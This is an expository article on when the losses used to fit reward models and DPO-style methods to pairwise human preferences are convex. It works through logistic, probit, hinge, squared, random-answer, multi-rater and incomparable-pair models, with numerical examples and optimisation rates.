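# Convexity in fitting reward models to pairwise choices, and how it is lost when features are learned

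## Pairwise choices, reward models and convexity

A reward model is a function that gives each option one number, its reward. The difference between two options' rewards predicts which one a person will choose. Developers of language models use reward models as stand-ins for human judgement. In the basic procedure described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

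Fitting the reward model is an optimisation problem. The developer picks a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the recorded choices, and an algorithm searches for the parameters that make the loss as small as possible. Convexity, a geometric property of the loss, largely determines whether the algorithm can reliably find the smallest value.

### One choice between two responses

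Suppose a person asks a language model how long to boil an egg and gets two responses. Response A is 20 words long and gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one. Response B is 120 words long, explains the chemistry of egg white and never gives a time. The person picks A.

To predict that pick, we describe each response by a few numbers, called features. Here the features are whether the response answers the question (1 or 0) and its length in hundreds of words. The feature map φ is the function that turns a prompt and response into a list of features. It gives (1, 0.2) for A and (0, 1.2) for B. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. With a weight of 2 on answering and −0.5 on length, A's reward is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 and B's is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

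The margin is the reward of the chosen option minus the reward of the rejected one, here 2.5. Multiplying the weights w by the feature difference, which is (1, −1), gives the same number:

m = w · (φ(A) − φ(B))

The Bradley–Terry model turns reward differences into probabilities. It assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If A's reward is 2.5 higher than the other option's, A has about a 92% chance of being chosen. The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the model as identifiable only up to an additive constant.

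The original Bradley-Terry model has no features and gives each competitor its own free score. This works when competitors meet often. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a public chatbot arena that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In preference data for reward models, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. Free scores also cannot predict anything about a response that has not yet been compared. Features solve both problems, because every comparison then provides information about the same few weights.

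The standard way to choose the weights is maximum likelihood: take the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the separate probabilities σ(m). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each choice therefore contributes −log σ(m), and substituting the definition of σ gives

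−log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

Both versions appear in the literature, as Lambert notes, and they are the same function. The total loss for n choices is the sum

L = log(1 + exp(−m₁)) + … + log(1 + exp(−mₙ))

At a margin of zero, the loss is log 2, about 0.693. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training language models against a reward, gives this value for two responses with equal scores. A loss that stays around 0.693 per choice is no better than a coin flip. In the egg example, the loss is 0.079. Had the person picked B, the margin would have been −2.5 and the loss 2.579. The loss is roughly the size of the margin for a confident mistake, and close to zero but always positive for a confident correct prediction.

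### Convexity, gradients and curvature

Picture the loss as a landscape in which each spot on the map is one setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss. Stretch a straight string between any two points of the surface. If the ground never rises above the string, whichever two points one picks, the function is convex. A bowl passes this test. Two valleys with a ridge between them fail it, since a string from one valley floor to the other would have to run through the ridge. Farina (2024), in *The special case of convex functions*, writes the condition as

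f((1 − t)x + ty) ≤ (1 − t)f(x) + t f(y), for every x and y and every t from 0 to 1

Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. To see why, suppose x is a local minimum and some distant point y has a lower value. The line segment joining the two points on the graph slopes downhill from x. Because the function is convex, its graph lies on or below this segment, so there are lower points right beside x, which contradicts x being a local minimum. The lecture notes *Convex Functions* give this result as the reason convex optimisation problems are tractable, since the usual algorithms have only local information and, for convex problems, that is enough.

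That information is mostly the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. The gradient points in the direction of steepest climb, and gradient descent takes repeated small steps the opposite way. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* derives the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss as a sum of residuals, observed outcome minus predicted probability, so surprising choices move the scores most. The person who picks A, as predicted, leaves a residual of about 0.08, whereas picking B would have left one about twelve times as large.

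Gradient descent comes to rest where the gradient is zero. For a general function this proves little, because local maxima have zero gradient too, and so do saddle points. A saddle point is a flat spot from which the ground climbs in some directions and drops in others, like the top of a mountain pass; the function x² − y² has one at the origin. Course notes from Stanford add the case of x³, which is flat at zero without having a minimum there. For a differentiable convex function the ambiguity disappears. Any point of zero gradient is a global minimum, as notes from Princeton (2018) state, so a person fitting the model can verify the answer by computing one gradient and never has to explore the rest of the landscape. (Convexity does not ensure that a lowest point exists. The curve log(1 + exp(−m)) is itself convex and falls forever.)

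The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how a function's slopes change from place to place. For x² − y² it has 2 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the surface curves up along x and down along y. Those two numbers are its eigenvalues, the curvatures along the matrix's principal directions. A twice-differentiable function is convex exactly when the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least zero everywhere. Slides from Stanford list this test beside the string test. Checking the Hessian only near the point where an algorithm stopped is not enough, because a surface can be bowl-shaped there and still have a deeper valley elsewhere.

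### A short history

Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to rate players in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Economists reached the same formula through the theory of choice. In Daniel McFadden's conditional logit, the probability of choosing an alternative is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. With two alternatives, this is Bradley–Terry with a linear reward. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) pointed out that the log-likelihood is strictly concave, so maximising it is equivalent to minimising a convex function, and "efficient computer programs can be written". He warned that a model without this structure might require considerably more computation. Bierlaire, who credits the result to a 1974 paper by McFadden, states that it requires utility to be linear in the parameters. The move to deep neural networks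 came with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained networks to predict which clip they preferred. The earlier work they built on had assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features.

### Convex in the margin or convex in the parameters

McFadden's model and the 2017 networks have nearly the same per-example loss, but only McFadden's comes with a guarantee that every local minimum is global. The confusion arises because "the loss is convex" doesn't specify the variable, which could be the margin or the parameters that the algorithm adjusts.

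The loss is convex in the margin regardless of how the rewards are produced. Farina lists log(1 + exp(x)) among the standard convex functions, and reversing the sign of x only mirrors the curve, so it stays convex. For example, the loss is 2.127 at a margin of −2 and 0.127 at a margin of 2. The midpoint of the straight line between these two points is 1.127, which is above the actual loss of 0.693 at margin zero, as convexity requires.

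Small changes to the loss can remove even its convexity in the margin. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so no choice ever gets a predicted probability below 5%. The loss therefore stays below log 20, about 3, however wrong the margin is. A convex function that decreases anywhere must rise without limit to the left, so their loss is not convex in the margin. The assumption was still sensible, because raters do make mistakes and using a neural network had already given up the guarantees of convexity.

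Whether the loss is convex in the parameters depends on how the parameters produce the margin. With fixed features, the margin is linear in the weights. A convex function of a linear expression is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions, so the total loss is convex in the weights. Now suppose a single parameter θ sets the margin through m = θ². The loss is still the same convex function of m, but as a function of θ it is about 0.018 at θ = ±2 and 0.693 at θ = 0. It is therefore not convex in θ, and the gradient is zero at its maximum, θ = 0. Training the feature map together with the weights also makes the margin nonlinear in the parameters, so convexity is no longer guaranteed.

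### How a language model becomes a reward model

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a hidden state for each one. A hidden state is a long list of numbers: 2,048 of them in the small Llama model behind *OR Else*. Ordinarily a last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers put a linear head in that layer's place, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. *CRISP* (2026), a project on culturally appropriate answers, writes the reward as

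r(x, y) = w · h_last + b

where x is the prompt, y the response and h_last the hidden state at the last token. The constant b cancels out of every margin, so no amount of preference data can determine it.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this design, combined with the Bradley–Terry loss, as the standard recipe and notes that it discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. The last token is the natural one to keep because these networks process text from left to right, so only the final hidden state can depend on the whole prompt and response.

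In the terms of the egg example, the network up to h_last is the feature map, and the head holds the weights. Thousands of learned features replace the two chosen by hand. They are useful from the start because the network has already learned to model text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives this as the reason for building the reward model from the language model and randomly initializing only the final linear layer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, on people's rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts.

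The developer must also choose which parameters to train on the preference data. *CRISP* trains all of them, in both the transformer and the head. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a new linear head together with a LoRA adapter, a comparatively small set of added parameters that changes what the transformer computes. This leaves far fewer parameters to train, but the features still change while the head is being trained, so the margin is not linear in the trained parameters.

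Freezing the transformer, which means holding its parameters fixed, is not enough to restore convexity. *OR Else* freezes its Llama network and trains only a head, but the head has a hidden layer of 512 units and about a million parameters. The features in that layer are learned together with the weights that follow it. After three passes over 8,000 preference pairs, the model ordered only 60–61% of its training pairs correctly. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the features were poor, the labels were noisy, or the optimization was unfinished. With a linear head on the same frozen features, the loss would be convex, so running the algorithm until the gradient vanished would rule out unfinished optimization.

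Some developers combine the approaches. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) first trains LoRA adapters and a scalar head on preference pairs. It then freezes the adapted network and fits five linear probes, each a weighted sum of features, to hidden states from six of the network's layers. The preference data have shaped the features, but the features stay fixed while the probes are fitted.

Training a linear head on frozen hidden states with the Bradley–Terry loss is a convex problem. Sun and colleagues trace the linear model to a 1973 paper by Springall and observe that it reduces to logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on the difference between two sets of features. For neural networks, they call it "unrealistic" to assume that training reaches the global minimum. Their theorem on the accuracy of neural reward models therefore includes the gap between the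 fitted loss and the lowest possible loss as a separate quantity, and it holds only when that gap is small enough.

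## Checking whether the loss is convex

A developer can find out on paper, before training anything, whether a fit comes with the guarantee that every local minimum is global. Two questions settle most cases:

1. Is the per-example loss a convex function of the margin?
2. Is the margin a linear function of the parameters that the algorithm will adjust? (Adding a fixed constant to the margin does no harm.)

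If both answers are yes, the total loss is convex.

### Why the test works

Take one choice with feature difference x, and let the margin be m(w) = w · x + c for some fixed c. Let u and v be any two settings of the weights and t any number from 0 to 1. Because the margin is linear,

m((1 − t)u + tv) = (1 − t)m(u) + t m(v)

Now apply a per-example loss f to both sides. If f is convex, then

f(m((1 − t)u + tv)) = f((1 − t)m(u) + t m(v)) ≤ (1 − t)f(m(u)) + t f(m(v))

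The left-hand side is the loss at a point between u and v, and the right-hand side is the height, at that point, of the straight line joining the losses at u and v. The loss for each choice is therefore convex in the weights. Adding the inequalities for all n choices shows that the total loss is convex too.

For a single choice, the first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Moving the weights along x moves the margin over the whole number line, so the loss traces out all of f, including any stretch where f fails the string test. The second condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because a decreasing convex function of a concave margin is also convex. But if the person had picked the other option, the margin would have had the opposite sign. A function and its negative are both concave only if the function is linear, so the margin must be linear to guarantee convexity whatever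 people choose.

### The curvature of the logistic loss

For the Bradley–Terry loss we can also compute the Hessian directly. Write p = σ(m) for the predicted probability of the choice that the person made. The slope of log(1 + exp(−m)) is −(1 − p), and its second derivative is p(1 − p). Each differentiation with respect to the weights brings out one factor of x, so a single choice has gradient −(1 − p)x and Hessian p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where xxᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ. For n choices,

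H = p₁(1 − p₁)x₁x₁ᵀ + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)xₙxₙᵀ

The curvature in any direction v of length one is

vᵀHv = p₁(1 − p₁)(v · x₁)² + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)(v · xₙ)²

Every term is a square times a positive number, so the sum can't be negative, and neither can any eigenvalue.

In the egg example, x is (1, −1) and p is 0.924, so p(1 − p) is about 0.070. The Hessian has 0.070 on the diagonal and −0.070 off it, with eigenvalues 0.14 and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction (1, 1), because raising both weights by the same amount does not change the margin. Convexity allows flat directions like this.

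*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) derives this Hessian while bounding the error of a fitted linear reward. The derivation starts with a separate term for each outcome. The two terms are equal because swapping the options changes x to −x and p to 1 − p, which leaves p(1 − p)xxᵀ unchanged. At given weights, the curvature therefore depends on which pairs people compared, not on which option they chose.

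The loss's curvature with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), and limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors keep it above a positive bound. If no feature vector is longer than L and the weight vector is no longer than B, every margin lies between −2LB and 2LB, so p(1 − p) is at least 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)). This lower bound is about 0.105 when LB is 1 and about 0.000045 when LB is 5, and the difference affects how fast some algorithms converge.

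All of this assumes a fixed feature map. Zhu and colleagues say in a footnote that InstructGPT's features could change during reward learning, but that they keep the features fixed to simplify the analysis. When the features are trained, the Hessian gains a second term from the curvature of the margin, and this term can be negative.

### Comparing the losses in use

Developers also apply losses other than the logistic loss to a margin. The probit model replaces σ with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so its loss is −log Φ(m). The second derivative of this loss is h(h + m), where h is the standard normal density at m divided by Φ(m). Since h is positive, the second derivative is positive when m ≥ 0. When m is negative, a standard bound on the tail of the normal distribution gives h > −m, so the second derivative is positive there too.

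Some methods train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the logistic loss. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), and identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss such as (m − 1)². The hinge loss has a corner at m = 1, so it has no second derivative there and the Hessian test doesn't apply. It still passes the string test, because the larger of two linear functions is always convex. The squared loss has second derivative 2 everywhere, so it is convex.

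Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, group these losses into one family and add others from the older classification literature. They require a loss to be convex and to slope downward at a margin of zero. Convexity alone would allow exp(m), which is lowest when the model is confidently wrong.

| Loss | Formula | At m = −4 | At m = 4 | Convex in m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
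| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 4.02 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Probit | −log Φ(m) | 10.36 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 5.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | 25.00 | 9.00 | Yes |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | 54.60 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Truncated quadratic | (max(0, 1 − m))² | 25.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(m))² | 0.96 | 0.00 | No |
| Logistic with 10% random answers | −log(0.9σ(m) + 0.05) | 2.72 | 0.07 | No |

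The squared loss oddly assigns a loss of 9 to a confident correct prediction. This doesn't make it non-convex, because convexity doesn't require a loss to keep falling as the margin grows. The penalty is deliberate. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues explain in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) that the quadratic keeps the trained model's probability ratios from moving too far from the starting model's.

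Tang and colleagues mistakenly count the Savage loss among the convex ones. It equals 0.964 at a margin of −4 and 0.25 at zero. If it were convex, it would be at most 0.607, the average of those values, at −2, but it is 0.776 there. Its second derivative is negative at every margin below −log 2, about −0.69.

The most obvious loss, one point for each wrong prediction, is not convex either. It is a step function, flat on both sides of zero. Tang and colleagues present the convex losses as approximations to it.

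Rankings pass the test. In the Plackett–Luce model, a person ranks K responses by picking the best, then the best of those left, and so on, and each pick has a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. The loss for picking option c from a set is

log Σₖ exp(w · (φₖ − φ_c))

where k runs over the set and φₖ is the feature vector of option k. There are now several margins per pick, but all are linear in the weights, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex in all of them together. The Hessian makes this visible: it is the covariance matrix of the feature vectors under the model's own pick probabilities. The curvature in direction v is the variance of v · φₖ, and a variance is never negative. With two options it reduces to p(1 − p)xxᵀ, since p(1 − p) is the variance of a biased coin flip.

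InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and added up the logistic losses. This sum is also convex. Zhu and colleagues prove that both this method and maximising the full ranking likelihood converge to the true weights, and that the full likelihood gives the smaller variance in large samples. Since both losses are convex, the choice between them depends on how well they use the data.

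### When the margin is linear in something other than reward weights

The second question applies to whatever parameters the algorithm adjusts, which need not be the weights of a reward model. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011) uses judgements of the form "a is more like b than like c". Its parameters are the entries of a similarity matrix K, and the margin, K_ab − K_ac, is linear in them. The paper therefore presents the logistic model as a convex alternative to its main model. The logistic model fit the data well but worked poorly for selecting the next question, because it favoured extreme comparisons. To tell whether someone's hair length is x or x + 1, it would compare that person with a bald person and with someone whose hair length is 2x + 1. If we instead write each similarity as a product of fitted coordinates, the margin contains products of parameters, so it is no longer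 linear.

DPO is the more important case. It trains a language model π directly, and its margin compares how far π has raised the probability of each response above that under a fixed reference model μ:

m = β log(π(chosen)/μ(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/μ(rejected))

Here β is a fixed positive number. A log-linear policy is one whose probabilities are exponentials of a weighted sum of fixed features ψ, rescaled to add up to one:

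log π(y | x) = θ · ψ(x, y) − log Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(θ · ψ(x, y′)) over all responses y′

The normalising constant Z(x) depends on θ in a complicated, nonlinear way. But it is the same for every response to one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract:

m = β θ · (ψ(x, chosen) − ψ(x, rejected)) − β log(μ(chosen)/μ(rejected))

The last term doesn't involve θ. What remains is linear, so the DPO loss is convex in θ. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reach the same form and describe it as logistic regression with one extra dimension for the fixed offset. (Their version leaves out the β in front of the offset, which has no bearing on convexity.)

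In DPO, the log Z terms cancel only when both responses answer the same prompt. A comparison across prompts would leave log Z(x) − log Z(x′) in the margin. A linear reward model has no such restriction, and Zhu and colleagues note that their results carry over to comparisons across different prompts.

Real language models are not log-linear over whole responses either. They multiply the probabilities of successive tokens, and each token's probability has a normalising constant that depends on the preceding text. Once two responses diverge, their preceding texts differ and the constants no longer cancel. The DPO margin is therefore generally nonlinear even if the developer trains only the model's last layer. The convexity result for log-linear policies is useful for theory, but it does not show that the DPO loss is convex in practice.

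Changing DPO's margin can also make the loss nonconvex. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that two popular extensions fit within a general theory of human choice. One subtracts a constant from the margin, which does not affect convexity. The other, used in SimPO, divides each response's log-probability by its length. Under a log-linear policy, the two copies of log Z(x) then no longer cancel if the lengths differ, and the loss can curve downward when people choose the longer response. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, of 20 and 10 tokens, and a single parameter θ raises the score of the longer one. If the person picks the longer one, the second derivative of the logistic loss at θ = 0 is about −0.005.

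### Allowing for random answers

Even with fixed features, the training loss can be non-convex if the per-example loss is not convex. For example, with the 10% rate of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the probability of the observed choice is 0.9p + 0.05, and the loss is −log(0.9p + 0.05). They kept the rate constant because raters still make errors when one option is far better than the other.

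The loss never exceeds log 20, about 3.0, so it can't be convex unless it is constant, because a convex function on the whole number line that is bounded above must be constant. To prove this, suppose f is convex and f(a) > f(b) for some a < b. Extend the line through these two points to the left of a. The graph of f must stay on or above this line, because if it dipped below at some point z, the chord from z to b would pass below the graph at a, which convexity rules out. The line rises without limit to the left, so f does too. If f(a) < f(b), the same argument works to the right. The total loss over n choices is at most n log 20, so adding more data doesn't make it convex.

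The second derivative of the loss is negative when p is below about 0.187, which corresponds to a margin below −1.47, so the loss is not convex there. These are the choices to which the model assigns a low probability.

The random-answer loss can have more than one local minimum even with one feature and one weight w. Suppose people make six choices, and the feature difference is 1 in four of them, −1 in another and −10 in the last. The loss has a local minimum near w = −0.16, where it totals 3.92, and another near w = 1.61, where it totals 5.50. Between them it rises to about 5.80. Gradient descent with small steps from w = 1 ends at the worse minimum. There, the choice with difference −10 has a margin of −16, but its loss has levelled off at 3.0 because it is in effect treated as a random answer. The ordinary logistic loss for that choice would be 16, and the total logistic loss has only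 one minimum on these data, near −0.16.

The same flatness makes the loss robust to labelling errors. At a margin of −6, its slope is about 0.04 in magnitude, compared with nearly 1 for the logistic loss, so one mislabelled pair with that margin hardly changes the weights.

Averaging losses instead of probabilities allows for errors while keeping the loss convex. If ℓ is the logistic loss and m is the margin, the loss for one choice becomes 0.95ℓ(m) + 0.05ℓ(−m), as if each person had cast 5% of a vote for the other option. This is convex because a sum of convex functions with positive multipliers is convex. Its minimum is at a margin of log 19, about 2.94, and raising the margin further increases the loss. But the loss still grows in proportion to the size of a mistake, and a mislabelled pair keeps most of its influence on the fit. Christiano and colleagues treated ties in this convex way,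 recording half a choice for each clip when a person marked two as equally good.

The boundedness argument also shows that sigmoid-shaped losses are not convex. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses that people have marked good or bad, so m is a response's implicit reward minus a reference level instead of a margin between two responses. Up to a constant factor, the loss for a good response is 1 − σ(m), which lies between 0 and 1 and is concave where m is negative.

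Zhou and colleagues argue that convexity is dispensable. Their main theorem shows that combining any strictly increasing function of the negated margin, used as the loss, with any model of choice in a broad class yields a combination with an underlying strictly proper loss. A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The theorem permits sigmoid-shaped losses but excludes IPO's squared loss, which falls and then rises. They also observe that almost all variants of DPO still use convex losses. I don't think their result conflicts with the case for convexity, because an algorithm may fail to reach the minimum of a nonconvex loss even if that loss is strictly proper.

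### Raters who differ

Preference data usually come from many people, some more careful than others. A natural model gives rater j a reliability aⱼ and sets the margin to aⱼ(w · x), so that a careless rater's choices are closer to coin flips. The loss stays convex if the developer knows the reliabilities in advance, because the margin is still linear in w. If the algorithm fits the reliabilities together with the weights, the margin contains products of parameters, and convexity is no longer guaranteed.

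Suppose there is one rater with reliability a, one weight w and one choice with feature difference −1, so the margin is −aw. The logistic loss is 0.693 both at a = 4, w = 0 and at a = 0, w = 4. If the loss were convex, it would be at most 0.693 halfway between these points, but at a = 2, w = 2 the margin is −4 and the loss is 4.018. The same thing happens with 0.01 in place of zero, so requiring reliabilities to be positive doesn't make the loss convex. The loss is still convex in w for fixed reliabilities and in the reliabilities for fixed w. An algorithm can therefore alternate between two convex problems, but this doesn't guarantee the lowest loss overall.

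Effects that add to the margin leave the loss convex. If a rater tends to favour whichever response appears first, the developer can add a fitted constant to the margin when the chosen response came first and subtract it when it came second. The margin is still linear in the weights and the constant together.

Mixtures of rater types fail for a different reason. Suppose half of the raters choose according to weights w₁ and half according to w₂, and nobody knows which raters are in which half. The probability of a choice is the average of σ(w₁ · x) and σ(w₂ · x), so swapping w₁ and w₂ changes neither the predictions nor the loss. If the loss were convex, the midpoint between a solution and its swapped version would fit at least as well as they do. But at that midpoint both types have the same weights, (w₁ + w₂)/2, so the model has only one type. The loss is therefore not convex whenever two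 types fit the data better than one. The random-answer model is also a mixture, in which 10% of answers come from a type whose weights are all zero.

### Pairs that people cannot compare

Sometimes a person can't say which option is better because each is better in a different way. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as incomparable and left those pairs out of the data. In a 2025 master's thesis, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, Bianconi tries to learn from such pairs instead. Each option gets a separate reward for each objective, and the expert can label the first option better, the second better, the two equally good, or the two incomparable.

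The thesis sets out conditions that a sensible model of the expert should meet, two of which matter for convexity. The probability of "incomparable" should approach one when the objectives disagree by a very large amount. It should be zero when the reward difference is the same on every objective, since there is then no trade-off.

With two objectives, consider reward differences of the form (t, −t), where the first option is better by t on one objective and worse by t on the other. As t goes to plus or minus infinity, the probability of "incomparable" approaches one, so its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, falls to zero. At t = 0 the probability is zero and the loss is infinite. A line segment joining two distant points on the graph, one on each side of t = 0, stays near zero, while the graph between them rises without limit. A convex function never rises above such a segment,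 so no model that meets both conditions has a convex likelihood loss. Bianconi states the result for the reward differences. It also holds for the weights of a linear reward, because changing the weights can produce any reward difference for a pair whose features differ.

The argument still holds without the extreme values, as long as "incomparable" is less likely at t = 0 than at two points, one on each side, where its probabilities are equal. This matters because Bianconi's own models don't meet the conditions exactly. Model A gives each label a score, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. The score for "incomparable" is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward differences across objectives, and the score for "equally good" is a fitted constant K. When all differences are zero, the probability of "incomparable" is 1/(3 + exp(K)), which is small for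 large K but never zero. The probability still rises in both directions from there, so Model A's loss is not convex.

Model C restores convexity by giving "incomparable" a constant score and dropping "equally good". All the scores are then constant or linear in the reward differences, so the loss is convex for linear rewards. Bianconi points out that this is the known Bradley–Terry model with ties, with the tie label renamed. A serious drawback is that the model can't distinguish a sharp trade-off from two equally good options. The other two scores depend only on the sum of the differences, so (5, −5) and (0, 0) get identical predictions.

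Bianconi tested this by fitting each model to 5,000 synthetic comparisons and measuring its Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, from the expert that produced the labels. When Model A was the expert, the average divergence was 0.0048 for a fitted Model A and 0.0792 for Model C. When Model B, a second non-convex design, was the expert, the divergence was 0.0043 for Model B and 0.1347 for Model C. Model C did best only on labels it had generated itself, so reaching the lowest loss is of little use if the model can't represent what the experts are doing.

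The non-convex models were also easy to fit, at least in a small test. Bianconi used a five-by-five grid world with three objectives and had a simulated expert label all 44,850 pairs of 300 random trajectories. Ten repeated fits of Model A ended with losses between 5,201.78 and 5,204.74, with a mean of 5,202.66 and a standard deviation of 1.08. Model B's losses had a mean of 13,277.83 and a standard deviation of 23.96, with one fit as high as 13,345.03. Bianconi concludes that the loss on larger and more realistic datasets has properties similar to those of a convex function.

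Ten runs are weak evidence for that conclusion. They could all have reached about the same loss and missed a lower minimum. The labels also came from simulated experts of the same kind as the fitted models, which real people are not. Nearly equal losses don't imply nearly equal rewards, either. Models A and B treat the three objectives alike, so reordering the objectives gives up to six different settings of the weights with exactly the same loss.

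## Fitting weights on fixed features

Because the loss is convex, fitting the weights is mostly routine. A developer computes a feature difference for each choice, scales the features, adds a penalty if necessary, and runs a solver until the gradient is small enough to guarantee that the loss is close to its minimum. It helps to minimise the mean loss over the n choices instead of the sum, because dividing by n doesn't move the minimum, and step sizes and penalties then don't depend on the amount of data.

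### Preparing the data

With frozen features, each response passes through the network only once. The developer stores the hidden states and subtracts the rejected response's from the chosen one's. For 8,000 pairs and 2,048 features, the sizes in *OR Else*, the resulting dataset is a table of about 16 million numbers.

Gradient descent can be slow when features are measured in different units. Suppose the two responses in a typical pair differ by 1 in whether they answer the question and by 100 words in length, and the two differences are uncorrelated. If the developer measures length in words, its mean squared difference is 10,000, compared with 1 for answering. The loss can then curve 10,000 times as sharply along the length weight as along the answering weight, so a gradient step small enough to avoid overshooting the best length weight barely moves the answering weight. Measuring length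 in hundreds of words removes the problem. Developers commonly divide every feature by the root mean square of its differences.

Many recipes for logistic regression also subtract each feature's mean. This is harmless before taking differences, since the mean cancels, but afterwards it removes the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is much of the information used in the fit. Adding an intercept is also a mistake if every row is chosen minus rejected, because the solver can push the loss towards zero just by raising the intercept without limit. To measure a bias towards the first response, the developer should record each row as first minus second and use the label to show which one won.

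A ridge penalty adds (λ/2)|w|² to the loss, where |w| is the length of the weight vector. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove that adding this term to a convex function makes it strongly convex, with curvature of at least λ in every direction, so there is exactly one minimum. In the egg example, the flat direction (1, 1) now has curvature λ. Features should be scaled before the penalty is added, because the penalty grows with the size of the weights, and a feature's units determine how large its weight has to be. Developers usually choose λ by measuring the loss on choices left out of the fit.

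### Step sizes and rates

The curvature p(1 − p) of the logistic loss never exceeds 1/4. Let Σ be the mean outer product of the feature differences, (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/n. The curvature of the mean loss then never exceeds

M = (largest eigenvalue of Σ)/4

in any direction, at any weights. M is the smoothness constant, and a ridge penalty adds λ to it. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, give the same constant and point out that the Hessian is largest at w = 0, where the model treats every choice as a coin flip. The mean squared length of the differences, divided by 4, is a quick upper estimate of M that requires no eigenvalues.

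A gradient step of size η lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηM/2)|g|², where g is the gradient. The loss is therefore guaranteed to fall for any η below 2/M. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/M, where it equals |g|²/(2M).

With that step size, the loss after k steps of gradient descent is at most MD²/(2k) above its minimum, where D is the distance from the starting point to a minimizer. Nesterov's accelerated method computes each gradient at a point slightly further along the direction of the last move. Each step takes about as much computation, but the bound shrinks like 1/k². If the loss is strongly convex, both methods converge geometrically, with the bound falling by a fixed factor at every step. That factor depends on the condition number M/μ, where μ is the smallest curvature.

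This illustration of the rates assumes M = 0.25 without a penalty and a minimum at distance 10 from the starting point, zero. The ridge rows use λ = 0.01, so μ = 0.01 and M = 0.26.

| Method | Bound on the gap after k steps | Steps that guarantee a gap of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | MD²/(2k) | 12,500,000 |
| Accelerated | 2MD²/(k + 1)² | 7,071 |
| Gradient descent with ridge | (1 − μ/M)ᵏ × starting gap | 343 |
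| Accelerated with ridge | 2(1 − √(μ/M))ᵏ × starting gap | 65 |

These are worst-case figures, and real fits usually finish much sooner. The ridge rows are for a slightly different problem, because the penalty moves the minimum.

### Newton's method on a small example

Newton's method approximates the function near the current weights w with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature, then moves to the quadratic's minimum (*Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, lecture notes, 2026). The new weights are w − H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian.

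Suppose there is one feature, the feature difference is always 1 for the first option minus the second, and people choose the first option in 3 of 4 comparisons. The mean loss is

f(w) = ¾ log(1 + exp(−w)) + ¼ log(1 + exp(w))

The mean loss has gradient σ(w) − ¾ and second derivative σ(w)(1 − σ(w)). Its minimum is 0.562, at w = log 3 ≈ 1.0986, where the model predicts 75%. At w = 0, the gradient is −0.25 and the second derivative is 0.25, so the first Newton step from there gives w = 1.000. The next two give 1.096 and 1.0986.

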